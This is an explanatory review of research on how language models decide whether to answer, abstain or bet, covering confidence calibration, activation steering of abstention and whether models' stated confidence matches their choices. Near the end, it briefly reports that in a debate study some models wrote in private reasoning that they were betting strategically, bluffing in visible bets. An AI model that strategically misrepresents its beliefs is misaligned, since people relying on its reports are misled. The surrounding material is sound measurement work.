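A person or a model may also reject bets out of habit. In *Psychological mechanisms of loss aversion*, Zhao, Walasek and Bhatia distinguish the weight people give to losses from two general biases against gambling. One is a fixed bias that counts equally against every gamble while the person weighs it up. The other is an inclination to reject a gamble before looking at the amounts at stake.

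An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Why do people reject mixed gambles?*, measured all of these in 49 people. Each person accepted or rejected 200 coin-toss gambles with gains and losses from $1 to $10. They rejected 71.5% of the gambles and tended to accept only when the gain was more than 1.75 times the loss. Rejecting took 1.30 seconds on average, and accepting took 1.72. People were quicker to reject even after the researchers allowed for the sums involved, as they would be if they started out inclined to reject. In the fitted model, most people had this inclination and gave extra weight to losses, with an average L of 2.11, but few had the fixed bias.

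Response times are of little use with a language model, because it takes about as long to produce "accept" as "reject". The tester has to rely on choices. For 50:50 bets with gain G and loss ℓ, a common statistical model is

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{accept})}{P(\text{reject})} = \alpha + \beta_G\,G - \beta_L\,\ell, \qquad L = \frac{\beta_L}{\beta_G}.$$

A negative α represents a general tendency to reject bets. If the tester leaves α out, the estimate of L will be too high. Suppose a model weighs gains and losses equally, with both β values at 1, but has an α of −2. It tends to accept only when the gain exceeds the loss by more than 2 points. It therefore accepts losses up to 2 points for a 4-point gain, as if L were 2, and losses up to 38 points for a 40-point gain, as if L were 1.05. Using bets of different sizes can expose this bias.

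Multiplying all the payoffs by the same factor may not expose a habit of declining that has nothing to do with the number of points. GPT-5 mini's choices hardly changed when Zong and colleagues did this, so they may have depended only on the ratios between the payoffs. A better test is a free bet, which earns 1 point if the answer is right and loses nothing if it is wrong, while refusing earns nothing. Loss aversion can't explain a refusal, and low confidence can explain one only if the model is certain that its answer is wrong. If the model refuses 15% of these bets, it probably has a habit of declining or has misunderstood the offer.

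Changing the response format can also help. Zhao and colleagues cite research in which people no longer gave extra weight to losses when they chose between a gamble and a sure $0, instead of accepting or rejecting the gamble. A tester could offer a model the same choice as options A and B, and swap the letters on half the trials. Llama 4 Maverick would be a good candidate for this test because it usually avoided the gamble in Marks and Vollberg's study, taking it 31.9% of the time when gambling had the higher expected value and 22.8% when it had the lower. No model of loss aversion fitted its choices well.

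If some caution remains, lotteries with known odds can show how much of it comes from underconfidence. Suppose a model starts to accept even bets on its own answers at an 80% chance of being right, as measured by repeated forced-answer runs. In a lottery whose odds the prompt states, it starts to accept even bets at a 60% chance of winning. These correspond to odds of 4 to 1 and 1.5 to 1. The model doesn't have to judge its own knowledge in the lottery, so loss aversion and habit together account for a factor of 1.5. The remaining factor of 4/1.5, or about 2.7, would be underconfidence, meaning that the model treats an answer with a 73% chance of being right as if the chance were 50%.

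This calculation assumes that the model treats both kinds of bet alike, but people may not. *The role of risk aversion in non-conscious decision making* measured each person's risk aversion separately and used it to predict their bets in the card-deck task from the original wagering study. The separate measure explained only part of the betting pattern and didn't correlate with the risk aversion that the same people showed in the card task. Models may also treat the two kinds of bet differently, since those tested by Wu and colleagues followed the payoffs in simple gambles but mostly ignored them when they also had to answer a difficult question.

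We can use matching probability to check whether the model in the example is underconfident. If it is, it should be indifferent between a 50% lottery and an answer with a 73% chance of being right. If its matching probability for such answers is instead close to 73%, its confidence is accurate, and its reluctance to bet on them must come from how it treats possible losses on its own answers.

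## Testing whether confidence drives the choice

A model may decline questions mostly when its confidence is low, but the low confidence may not be the cause. An obscure topic could lower its confidence and separately lead it to decline. Kumaran and colleagues ran a four-phase experiment to find out whether low confidence causes models to decline. They measured confidence without an opt-out, used it to predict abstention, altered a model's internal activity to see whether abstention changed, and told the models how much confidence to require.

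### Predicting abstention from an earlier run

In phase 1, GPT-4o, DeepSeek 671B, Qwen 80B and Gemma 3 27B answered the thousand trivia questions with no opt-out. The researchers took the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence. The raw probabilities were too high, so they divided the model's score for each option, z, by a constant k before converting the scores to probabilities:

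$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/k}}$$

They used a separate set of a thousand questions to choose the k that matched confidence to accuracy most closely. For GPT-4o, k was 4.1. If its raw probability for Sugeno was 99% and the other three names shared the rest equally, its adjusted confidence would be 57%.

Phase 2 repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain, which GPT-4o chose more than half the time. Its confidence in phase 1 predicted which questions it abstained on, and an extra 10 points of confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. Its threshold for answering was an adjusted confidence of about 77%, which corresponds to a raw probability above 99%.

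Taking the confidence from phase 1 avoids a circular result. In phase 2 the five probabilities add up to 100%, so when the probability of abstaining rises, the total probability of the answers must fall. Confidence measured in phase 2 would therefore predict abstention almost by definition.

The researchers compared how well confidence and three other measures predicted GPT-4o's choices, using a pseudo-R² that is 0 for a useless predictor and approaches 1 for a perfect one. Confidence was clearly the best predictor, scoring 0.106, compared with 0.019 for the question's difficulty, 0.017 for its wording and topic, and 0.005 for how closely Wikipedia articles matched it. All four together reached only 0.139, leaving most of the variation in the choices unexplained.

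"Difficulty" here meant the share of 20 runs, with the options in different orders, in which GPT-4o itself got the question right. That share also estimates the model's chance of being right, yet GPT-4o's abstentions hardly followed it. They followed its confidence in one particular run much more closely. This counts against difficulty as the main cause of abstention, but it also helps explain why abstaining raised GPT-4o's accuracy so little.

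The experiment is less convincing about difficulty cues. Ackerman measured how hard a question looks to the model by asking how many people would know the answer, but none of the other predictors in this experiment measures that. The measure of wording and topic kept only 23% of the variation in the full numerical description of the questions, and the Wikipedia search failed for 320 questions. A topic's obscurity could therefore still have influenced both confidence and abstention.

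Confidence predicted abstention in the other three models too, though they switched from declining to answering at different levels of confidence.

| Model | Right when forced | Abstained | Right when answering | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 77% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 74% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 68% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 38% |

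The fourth column is calculated from the reported numbers of right and wrong answers. The paper's text gives 73.1% for Qwen and 60.5% for Gemma, which don't match those counts. The researchers also tested a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, but left it out of the analysis because it abstained only 4% of the time. Their results therefore describe models that opt out fairly often.

### Changing the model's internal activity

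Phase 3 used activation steering. A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token. Researchers can average these numbers separately over prompts where the model is confident and prompts where it isn't, then subtract the second average from the first to get a direction in the model's internal activity. Adding this direction while the model processes a new prompt should push it towards the confident state, and subtracting it should do the opposite.

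Kumaran and colleagues needed access to the model's internal activity, so they used Gemma, whose weights are public. They ranked phase 2 questions by margin, the probability of Gemma's best answer minus the probability of abstaining, and picked 25 with a large margin and 25 with a small one. In the large-margin group, Gemma's best answer had an average probability of 64% and abstaining had 12%. In the small-margin group, the averages were 29% and 27%. Gemma had answered all 50 questions correctly, so the direction would not just separate right answers from wrong ones.

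The researchers added or subtracted the direction at the last token of the prompt while Gemma processed 500 other questions. The change was only 1.5% to 6% of the usual size of the activity, but it had a large effect on abstention. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

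Steering mainly changed how many questions Gemma answered. At the cautious extreme, it answered 33.5% of the questions and got 59.2% of those right. At the bold extreme, it answered 93% and got 53.7% of those right. If the bold version also answered everything the cautious version did, and equally well, it got about 51% of the extra questions right, so the questions Gemma answered at both extremes were only slightly easier for it than the extra ones.

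This is strong evidence that the direction affects abstention. Whether the direction represents confidence is harder to establish.

### Was it confidence that changed?

Gemma almost abstained on the small-margin questions, so the direction may partly represent a tendency to produce the token "5", the label for abstaining. Strengthening that tendency would increase abstention even if Gemma's confidence in each of the four answers stayed the same.

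Kumaran and colleagues say they used phase 2 because steering usually works best when the direction comes from the same setting it is applied in, and because only phase 2 contains the confidence signal the model uses to decide whether to abstain. They also balanced the two groups so that a preference for a particular answer number couldn't produce the direction. These precautions are sensible, but they don't rule out a preference for option 5.

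The researchers also ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. They attributed 67.1% of the effect of steering to a shift in confidence and 26.2% to a change in how confidence led to abstention. Controlling for difficulty gave a similar result. Their measure of the shift in confidence was

$$M = \Delta(\text{probability of the best answer}) - \Delta(\text{probability of abstaining}).$$

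Gemma always gave the option with the highest probability, so it abstained whenever option 5 was more probable than the best answer. M measures how much steering changed the margin between the two. The margin before steering and the value of M together determine whether Gemma abstained, so it is unsurprising that M accounts for most of the effect.

For example, suppose Gemma gives its best answer a probability of 37%, the other three answers 38% in total, and abstaining (option 5) 25%. An intervention that only triples the weight of option 5 changes these to about 25%, 25% and 50%. M is then about −0.37, which looks like a large loss of confidence, even though the best answer still has 49% of the probability given to the four answers. A better measure would leave out option 5 and recalculate the probabilities of the four answers alone.

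The percentages are also hard to interpret because the remaining direct effect equals another 39% of the total. The researchers note that the parts don't have to add up to the total in this kind of statistical model, and maintain that their relative sizes are still meaningful.

Another problem is that the prompt in phases 2 and 3 warned that "some questions may have NO correct answer among the options". Kumaran and colleagues point out that every question did have a correct answer, but the models had no way of knowing that. A model that followed the warning would choose option 5 when no option looked right, which isn't the same as being unsure which one is right. In the example question, the 2010 award went to Michio Sugeno, so a model that knows this might reject "Michael Sugeno". Phase 4 is better evidence here because its prompt didn't include the warning.

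Other results make it less likely that steering only affected the token "5". Gemma's activity in phase 1, recorded just before it answered and when it had no option to abstain, predicted which questions it would decline in phase 2. Something relevant to abstaining was therefore present before the opt-out appeared. However, the activity still predicted abstention well (an area under the ROC curve of 0.77) after the researchers accounted for token-probability confidence and stated confidence. Difficulty, wording and topic didn't explain this either. Gemma's choices therefore depend on something that neither measure of confidence captures, and the researchers don't know what it is.

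In a follow-up experiment, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) first had models answer questions and rate their confidence, without mentioning abstention. Each model later saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a fictitious user or say "I don't know". In Gemma 4, a newer version, steering along a direction linked to stated confidence changed how often the model abstained. This time, the direction came from the first stage, when the model had no opt-out, so a preference for the abstention token is a much less plausible explanation.

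### Telling the models how confident to be

In Phase 4, the prompt gave the models a new criterion for answering. It told them to judge privately, on a scale from 0 to 100, how likely their answer was to be right. If this figure was above a threshold, they were to give the answer, and otherwise to reply "5" to ask an oracle model for advice. The threshold ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

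All four models declined more often as the threshold rose, unlike the models in RiskEval, which barely responded to stated penalties. The four models' confidence in phase 1 still predicted which questions they declined. For GPT-4o, adding confidence as a predictor alongside the threshold raised the pseudo-R² from 0.105 to 0.241.

The models didn't follow the threshold precisely, though. For GPT-4o, the threshold at which it declined half the time was approximately

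$$T_{50} = 1.80\,C - 97.6,$$

where C is its confidence in phase 1. At 80% confidence, it already declined half the time at a threshold of about 46%. The table gives the chance of declining at 80% confidence, calculated from the fitted curves.

| | Threshold at which it declines half the time | Declines at a threshold of 50% | Declines at a threshold of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact compliance | 80% | 0% | 100% |
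| DeepSeek 671B | 76% | 34% | 59% |
| Qwen 80B | 67% | 36% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54% | 45% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 53% | 80% |

Kumaran and colleagues describe DeepSeek as essentially well calibrated because its halfway point was close to 80%. But its choices changed so gradually that, at 80% confidence, it would still answer 41% of the time when the threshold was 90%. Gemma's halfway point was much too low, but its choices changed far more between thresholds of 50% and 90%.

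The researchers suggest that GPT-4o was cautious because it treated errors as worse than unnecessary abstentions. But it might instead have put its chance of being right below 80%, since C is the researchers' adjusted measure and not a number the model reported. As with bets, we can't tell from these choices alone whether a model is averse to errors or underconfident. A model might also opt out when its confidence is above the threshold because asking an oracle sounds more useful than saying nothing. That could help explain why GPT-4o declined almost half the questions at a threshold of 10%.

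Kumaran and colleagues also conclude that the thresholds changed the rule for abstaining while leaving the models' confidence essentially unchanged. Their main evidence is that confidence from phase 1 still predicted the choices. But that confidence came from a separate run with no threshold in the prompt, so the thresholds couldn't have affected it. A threshold of 90% might make a model doubt an answer it would otherwise have accepted, and this comparison wouldn't reveal that.

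Gemma's result needs more caution than the others. With the prompt used for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%, and the threshold had no significant effect. The researchers then had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt and chose the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. Choosing the prompt this way made a strong response to the threshold likely.

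They justify this by saying that they needed enough abstentions to study and that models differ in how well they follow a given wording. Thirteen of the 20 paraphrases produced more than 80% abstention at the top threshold, so the chosen one wasn't an outlier. The selection also didn't directly favour a link between confidence and abstention at a fixed threshold, so it is a smaller problem for the claim that Gemma uses its confidence than for the claim that it follows instructions. Still, Gemma's figures in the table come from a favourable prompt.

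### Stated confidence also predicts the choice

Token-probability confidence comes from the same probabilities that determine the answer. If it fully explained abstention, the model would not need to judge its answer separately. Kumaran and colleagues therefore also tested whether each model's verbal grades of its phase 1 answers predicted abstention.

These grades overlapped only partly with token-probability confidence and were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Their areas under the curve were 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for token probabilities on the same questions. But the grades still helped to predict abstention in phases 2 and 4 in all four models after the researchers accounted for token probabilities, difficulty, wording and topic. Adding the grades raised the pseudo-R² from 0.153 to 0.215 for GPT-4o in phase 2. The smallest gain was 0.002, for DeepSeek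 in phase 4.

The researchers used separate questions to convert each grade into a better estimate of accuracy. The converted grades still helped, so poor calibration doesn't explain the result, though the gains shrank for Gemma and DeepSeek. Kumaran and colleagues take this as evidence that a model makes a second judgement about its own answer, in addition to the strength of the answer itself, but they acknowledge that their data don't prove it. The grades could also reflect a general willingness to stand by an answer, which would influence abstention even if it had little to do with being right.

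Kumaran tested this possibility in the follow-up, using four models that answer without written reasoning and two sets of questions. In all eight combinations of model and question set, stated confidence predicted later abstention better than it predicted correctness, by 0.05 to 0.26 in area under the curve. Token probabilities usually predicted abstention and correctness about equally well. When Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that overlapped with token probabilities, the remainder still predicted abstention but barely predicted correctness.

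Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects readiness to commit to an answer. But a poor estimate of correctness could produce a similar pattern. If a model underestimated its chance of being right on a random set of questions, and used this estimate both to rate its answers and to decide whether to abstain, the errors would make its ratings and choices agree but wouldn't help the tester predict which answers were right. The model would still be basing its choices on its estimate of correctness, but the estimate would be inaccurate.

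### What the answer probabilities represent

Token probabilities may not estimate the chance that an answer is right, even if they influence abstention. A model could prefer an answer because it is familiar or comes first in the list. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) used statistical decision confidence, a theory from neuroscience, to look for signs of a better-founded signal.

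The theory starts with a choice between two options, such as which of two patches has the higher contrast. Let Δ be the true evidence, positive if it favours option A and negative if it favours B. The subject has only a noisy impression of it,

$$d = \Delta + \varepsilon,$$

where ε is random error. The subject chooses A if d is positive and B if it is negative. The further d is from zero, the more likely the choice is to be right, so the size of d contains everything the subject needs to calculate its confidence.

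For a language model, the researchers used the difference between the scores of the two answers, which is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If A has 90% and B has 10%, the difference is ln 9, or about 2.2. They checked whether this difference behaves like d, using four signatures:

1. The model chooses A more often as the evidence for A grows.
2. The answer difference moves from favouring B to favouring A as the evidence does.
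3. Among questions with equally strong evidence, the model is right more often when the answer difference is larger.
4. As the evidence gets stronger, the answer difference grows when the model is right and shrinks when it is wrong.

Strong evidence produces an error only if noise pushes the impression past zero, and the impression seldom lands far beyond it. This explains the fourth signature, which may seem odd because strong evidence should make a subject more confident. The table shows the effect for noise that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

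| Strength of evidence | Wrong choices | Average size of d when right | Average size of d when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 16% | 1.29 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 2% | 2.06 | 0.37 |

Researchers call the pattern a folded X because a graph of the last two columns has one rising line and one falling line. A signal can predict correctness well without producing this pattern, so the fourth signature is the hardest to meet.

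The theory also requires the impression to vary even when the evidence stays the same. An animal's senses provide this variation, but a language model computes the same scores every time it receives the same image. The researchers therefore made many images with the same strength of evidence but different irrelevant details, such as the exact pattern of noise or the position of a circle.

Qwen 2.5 7B showed all four signatures when it judged contrast, size and shape. Gemma 3 12B did too, except that on contrast its answer difference stayed flat on errors instead of falling. Gemma 4 12B showed the folded X on contrast and shape, and the reasoning model Gemini Flash 3 showed it on contrast, the only one of these three tasks it was tested on. The researchers left out Gemma 4's results on size, where it got only 50.9% right.

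In another task, closer to the trivia questions, Qwen had to say which of two cities had more people. It was right 61.8% of the time across 50,000 pairs. The true population ratio predicted its choices only weakly, but the answer difference still predicted correctness among pairs with similar ratios, and the folded X appeared. Gemma 3 gave similar results. This is evidence that the signal can work for remembered facts, although the tests covered only two small models and one kind of fact.

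To test whether the signal affected behaviour, the researchers showed Qwen its answers on the contrast task and told it to abstain if an answer had less than a 60% chance of being right. Qwen abstained on 87.7% of them, and 99.95% of the answers it kept were right. The answer difference predicted abstention better (area under the curve 0.840) than the strength of the evidence did (0.796). The answer difference also predicted abstention among images with equally strong evidence.

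At a threshold of 60%, Qwen should have kept most of the answers it withheld, because they were right 91.2% of the time. If abstaining earned 0.6 points and a right answer earned 1, Qwen's policy would score 0.65 points per question, while giving every answer would score 0.92. Kumaran and colleagues' description of this policy as near-optimal therefore applies only to which answers Qwen kept, not to how many.

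Qwen's choices matched a rule that abstains when the answer difference is small on 91.6% of trials. This figure also overstates the agreement, because both Qwen and the rule abstained on most trials. When the rule is set to keep as many answers as Qwen did, it keeps only about two-thirds of the same ones. The researchers chose the 60% wording to get enough of both choices to analyse, since stricter prompts made Qwen abstain almost always and more permissive ones almost never. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what predicts abstention than about whether Qwen can follow a threshold.

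The signatures were less clear in complicated scenes. Qwen and Gemini judged whether an object was present, or whether two groups had equal numbers of objects, in images that the researchers had blurred to different degrees. At the same level of blur, the models were still more likely to be right when the answer difference was larger. But on errors, the difference stayed flat or rose slightly as the images became clearer. Blur removes information without favouring either answer, so the researchers can't say what the theory predicts here and don't count the result as a failure of the theory. The signatures would also be difficult to test on most trivia questions, because nobody knows how much evidence a model has for each answer.

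A model that shows all four signatures might still not judge its answers separately from choosing them. The answer difference is just how much stronger one response is than the other, so these results are compatible with the response-strength explanation of animals' choices. They show that response strength can be a good indicator of whether an answer is right.

The signatures also don't show whether the answer difference represents a probability or the raw strength of the evidence. To find out, researchers would have to vary the evidence's reliability separately from its strength. If the difference represents a probability, a difference of 2 should mean the same accuracy for reliable and unreliable evidence. If it represents raw strength, the same difference would mean lower accuracy when the evidence was unreliable, and a tester who used one criterion for both kinds of evidence would accept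 more wrong answers.

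## Comparing choices with stated confidence

In the experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, stated confidence helped to predict which questions a model would decline. That is a fairly loose kind of agreement between a model's reports and its choices. A tester can check for three kinds:

1. Order: the model states lower confidence in the answers it withholds than in the ones it gives.
2. Rule: the model answers when its stated confidence is above the break-even probability, and declines when it is below.
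3. Selection: choices and reports pick out the same right answers. If the model answers 40 of 100 questions, the tester takes the 40 answers with the highest stated confidence and checks whether both sets contain the same right ones.

A model can pass one check and fail another. Suppose three models each state 90% confidence on 40 questions and get 36 right, 80% on another 40 and get 24 right, and 50% on the last 20 and get 6 right. With a penalty of 3, the break-even probability is 75%, so a model that acted on its stated confidence would answer the first 80 questions and skip the rest. The three models differ in which questions they choose to answer. The last column shows how many of the 60 right answers among those 80 questions each model chose to give.

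| | Questions answered | Average stated confidence, answered and declined | Choices that follow the rule | Right answers shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict model | The 40 at 90% | 90% and 70% | 60 of 100 | 36 of 36 |
| Well-informed model | 24 at 90% and 16 at 80%, all of them right | 86% and 73% | 60 of 100 | 24 of 36 |
| Careless model | All except four right answers at 90% | 78% and 90% | 76 of 100 | About 61 of 65 |

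The careless model follows the rule most often because it answers almost everything and the rule is to answer most questions. Yet it declines only answers in which it stated its highest confidence. Its 61 shared answers are no better than chance, since a random choice of 96 questions would share about 62. Both measures therefore need a comparison with chance.

Breaking the rule can improve the score. The models are overconfident at 80%, so following the rule would score 0, compared with +24 for the strict model and +40 for the well-informed one.

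### Stated confidence when the penalty changes

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models follow the break-even rule. Its test, RiskEval, used questions from GSM8K, GPQA Diamond (a subset of GPQA) and Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult set of expert-written questions. The prompt set the scoring: a right answer earned 1 point, "ABSTAIN" earned 0 and a wrong answer lost a stated number of points, from 0.1 to 100. Models were then asked for their best answer and a confidence figure.

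Stated confidence and abstention both changed little as the penalty for wrong answers rose. It was reasonable for confidence to stay steady, because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right, but abstention should have increased. At a penalty of 100, answering is worthwhile only when confidence is above 99%.

The wording may have encouraged the models to answer, since it mentioned abstaining only in the scoring rule and then asked for a "best answer". But Wang and colleagues also tried telling the models to abstain if they weren't confident enough, and this made almost no difference. That version still asked for a best answer, followed by the confidence figure, so a model that replied in that order had already answered when it wrote the figure.

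Wang and colleagues use two measures of agreement with the rule. Policy consistency is the share of questions on which the model's choice matches the rule applied to its stated confidence c. Regret is the expected number of points the model gives up by breaking the rule, if c is its true chance of being right:

$$\text{regret} = (1+\lambda)\,|c - t| \quad \text{when the choice breaks the rule, and 0 otherwise.}$$

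For example, a penalty of λ = 10 gives a break-even probability of about 91%. A model that answers at 80% confidence has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2. Abstaining would score 0, so the model's regret is 1.2. Dividing by 1 + λ gives a normalized regret of 0.11, which is the difference between 91% and 80%.

Policy consistency stayed high at penalties up to 5 and fell sharply at penalties of 10 and above on the two harder sets. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a change to unstable behaviour, but a model that never changed its behaviour would produce the same drop. For example, a model that answered every question and always stated 80% confidence would be 100% consistent at penalties below 4 and 0% consistent above 4.

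They also compared each model's score with the score it would have earned if its stated confidence had determined when it answered. To compare scores across penalties, they divided both by 1 + λ and called the result normalized utility.

The table gives results for seven of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more.

| | Average stated confidence | Policy consistency | Normalized regret | Utility, own choices | Utility, rule applied to stated confidence |
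|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | 0.368 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking version | 76% | 12% | 0.174 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | 0.159 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 89% | 40% | 0.084 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | 15% | 0.059 | −0.853 | −0.169 |
| Qwen3-Next, thinking version | 94% | 49% | 0.025 | −0.790 | −0.369 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 85% | 62% | 0.117 | −0.775 | −0.462 |

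Applying the rule improved every model's score, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the models had useful information about their errors but didn't act on it. The results support this only weakly, because all ten scores in the last column of the full results are below zero, the score for declining every question. The models' stated confidence was too high, so too many of the answers that passed the threshold were wrong.

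GPT-5-nano's large improvement comes mostly from declining more often. Its stated confidence averaged 51%, so a threshold of 91% or higher would exclude nearly all its answers and bring its score close to zero, whether or not its confidence was higher on correct answers. Qwen stated much higher confidence, so many of its wrong answers passed the threshold. Qwen also had the lowest regret of the ten models, because regret is calculated as if stated confidence were accurate.

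The information looks more useful on GPQA Diamond. At the same penalties, applying the rule raised GPT-5-mini's utility from −0.181 to +0.007 and Gemini-3-Flash's from −0.063 to +0.007. Both final utilities are small, but even answering every question correctly would score only 0.09 at a penalty of 10 and 0.01 at a penalty of 100.

On the school maths problems in GSM8K, GPT-5-nano's choices followed the rule only 2% of the time at high penalties. It answered nearly everything while stating an average confidence of 81%, which was too low for such easy questions. Its choices scored slightly better than the rule would have (0.005 compared with 0.002), but a tester who looked only at policy consistency would have judged them a failure.

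Other studies have found similar errors in stated confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports that models are overconfident on average, most of all on difficult tests, but substantially underconfident on easy ones. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2026) found that every model overestimated its chances of success, but most could still predict better than chance which tasks they would complete. This kind of overconfidence is more likely to disrupt agreement with the rule than agreement in order.

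### How confidence can matter when stakes don't

Confidence can predict which questions a model declines even if the stakes barely change how many it declines. The confidence determines the order in which the model gives up questions, while the penalty should determine how far down that order it stops answering. A hypothetical model might decline these questions out of 100:

| Stated confidence | Questions | Declined, penalty 1 | Declined, penalty 9 | Rule, penalty 1 | Rule, penalty 9 |
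|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 40 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 40 |
| 40% | 20 | 12 | 13 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 17 | 19 | 20 | 60 |

At either penalty, the model declines most of the questions where its stated confidence is 40% and almost none where it is 95%, so stated confidence predicts its choices well. But raising the penalty from 1 to 9 adds only two abstentions, while following the rule would add 40.

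A tester can measure the two effects separately by fitting

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{decline})}{P(\text{answer})} = \alpha + \gamma \ln\lambda - \beta \ln\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

Here β is the effect of stated confidence and γ is the effect of the penalty. A model that follows the rule, even if it switches gradually, has γ = β and α = 0. In the example, β is about 1.2 and γ is about 0.1. Kumaran and colleagues found a clear effect of confidence, and Wang and colleagues found almost no effect of the penalty. Both results could be true of the same model.

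### Asking about effort instead of confidence

A model's self-ratings might also be poor because "confidence" is the wrong thing to ask about. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to answer questions from 38 tasks and then rate themselves from 1 to 10 on confidence and six other qualities, including the effort the task took and their ability to do it. For most models, ratings of effort or ability separated right answers from wrong ones better than confidence did. Effort was most useful for reasoning tasks, while ability and confidence were more often the best predictors when the model had to recall facts, as in most of the trivia tests.

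The researchers then asked models to reflect on confidence, effort, ability or all three before deciding whether to answer difficult questions. The percentages in the table are each model's accuracy on the questions it answered. The numbers in brackets are F1 scores, which combine the share of declined questions that the model would have got wrong with the share of questions it was likely to get wrong that it declined.

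| | Forced to answer | No reflection | Confidence | Effort | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 28.2% | 32.2% (0.32) | 35.2% (0.49) | 39.4% (0.59) | 41.5% (0.58) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2% | 44.4% (0.42) | 45.7% (0.47) | 46.9% (0.55) | 53.4% (0.48) |
| GPT-5.2 mini | 38.5% | 44.8% (0.39) | 45.6% (0.42) | 45.7% (0.43) | 45.8% (0.43) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.4% | 52.5% (0.04) | 52.8% (0.06) | 53.0% (0.07) | 53.2% (0.05) |

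Reflecting on effort produced a higher F1 score than reflecting on confidence in all four models, but a model that gets most answers wrong can raise its F1 by declining more often. Claude would have scored 0.84 by declining everything, so its improvement could reflect a stricter criterion for answering as well as better choices.

Reflection also seems to have changed DeepSeek's answers. The model would have had to decline at least 28% of the questions, all of which it would otherwise have got wrong, to raise its accuracy from 38.2% to 53.4% by abstention alone. That would give an F1 of at least 0.63, but it scored 0.48. Some of its answers must have improved, so these figures don't measure abstention alone.

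Gemini is the clearest case of a model that doesn't use its own ratings when choosing whether to answer. The ratings it gave before answering helped to predict its errors, and more so when it reflected on effort or ability. But its F1 scores imply that it declined only about 2% to 4% of the questions, unless its choices were worse than random. A tester who saw only those choices would conclude that it had very little information about its errors.

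### Stated beliefs and bets

Reports and bets are also harder to compare if the two prompts contain different information. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal and colleagues asked seven models for the probability of future events, taken from questions on the forecasting site Metaculus. In a separate prompt, they gave each model $100 and the market's probability, and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. One version of this prompt asked the model to maximize its expected money, and another asked it to maximize the expected logarithm of its money. The direction of the bets matched the stated beliefs at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models' bets contradicted their stated beliefs more than half the time.

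To check that the models understood the task, Pal and colleagues first had them bet on a fair coin that the market priced at 25% or 75% for heads. All but one always chose the better side. But this check can't detect one likely mistake, betting on the more likely outcome regardless of price. Suppose a model gives an event a 70% chance and the market gives it 90%. A ticket that pays $1 if the event happens costs 90 cents but is worth only 70, so the model should bet against the event. A model making this mistake would bet on it and count as inconsistent. With a fair coin, neither outcome is more likely, so the same model might choose correctly.

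The directions of the bets in the two versions had a correlation of about 0.9, so the models seem to have used some stable basis for betting, but it was not simply the probability they had stated. The gap also appeared in a simpler task, where models could look up the answer to a trivia question if they weren't sure. Most looked up answers somewhat more often when their confidence was low, but for some models there was almost no relationship.

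*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* gives a more favourable picture of recent models. Smolin and Wilder asked each model 16 separate questions about each case, such as whether a patient had kidney disease or which player in a game of Werewolf was secretly the werewolf. In some questions they asked for a probability, and in others for a decision given a stated threshold, betting payoffs or penalties for errors. They then estimated the single number for each case that best explained all the replies. In the best models, one stated probability predicted the other replies more than 90% as well as a number based on all the available replies.

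These models were judging events in the world, not their own answers. The stated thresholds also ranged only from 5% to 33%, so the study doesn't show whether the same models would hold back at 90% or 99%. Its results are compatible with a model responding sensibly to modest stakes but still answering too often in RiskEval.

A model's choices can also contain information that its stated confidence leaves out, as with the well-informed model. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this with medical cases in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They asked a model for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, whether it would diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. If the probability reflected everything the model knew, also knowing its decision should not have improved a prediction of whether the patient had the condition.

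The decision added some information in all 16 combinations of model and medical task. Using it reduced prediction error by about 5% to 6% on average for DeepSeek R1 and two settings of GPT-5, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout, though the margins of error were wide. This could happen even if the models concealed no knowledge, because a model's stated probability may vary randomly around its usual estimate. A separate decision based on the same evidence would then add information as a second measurement.

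Models may also bet differently when others can see the bet. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), models bet on winning a debate, with their bets visible to their opponent, and some wrote in their private reasoning that they were betting strategically. A visible bet may be a bluff, so testers should keep bets private.

### Why choices and reports disagree

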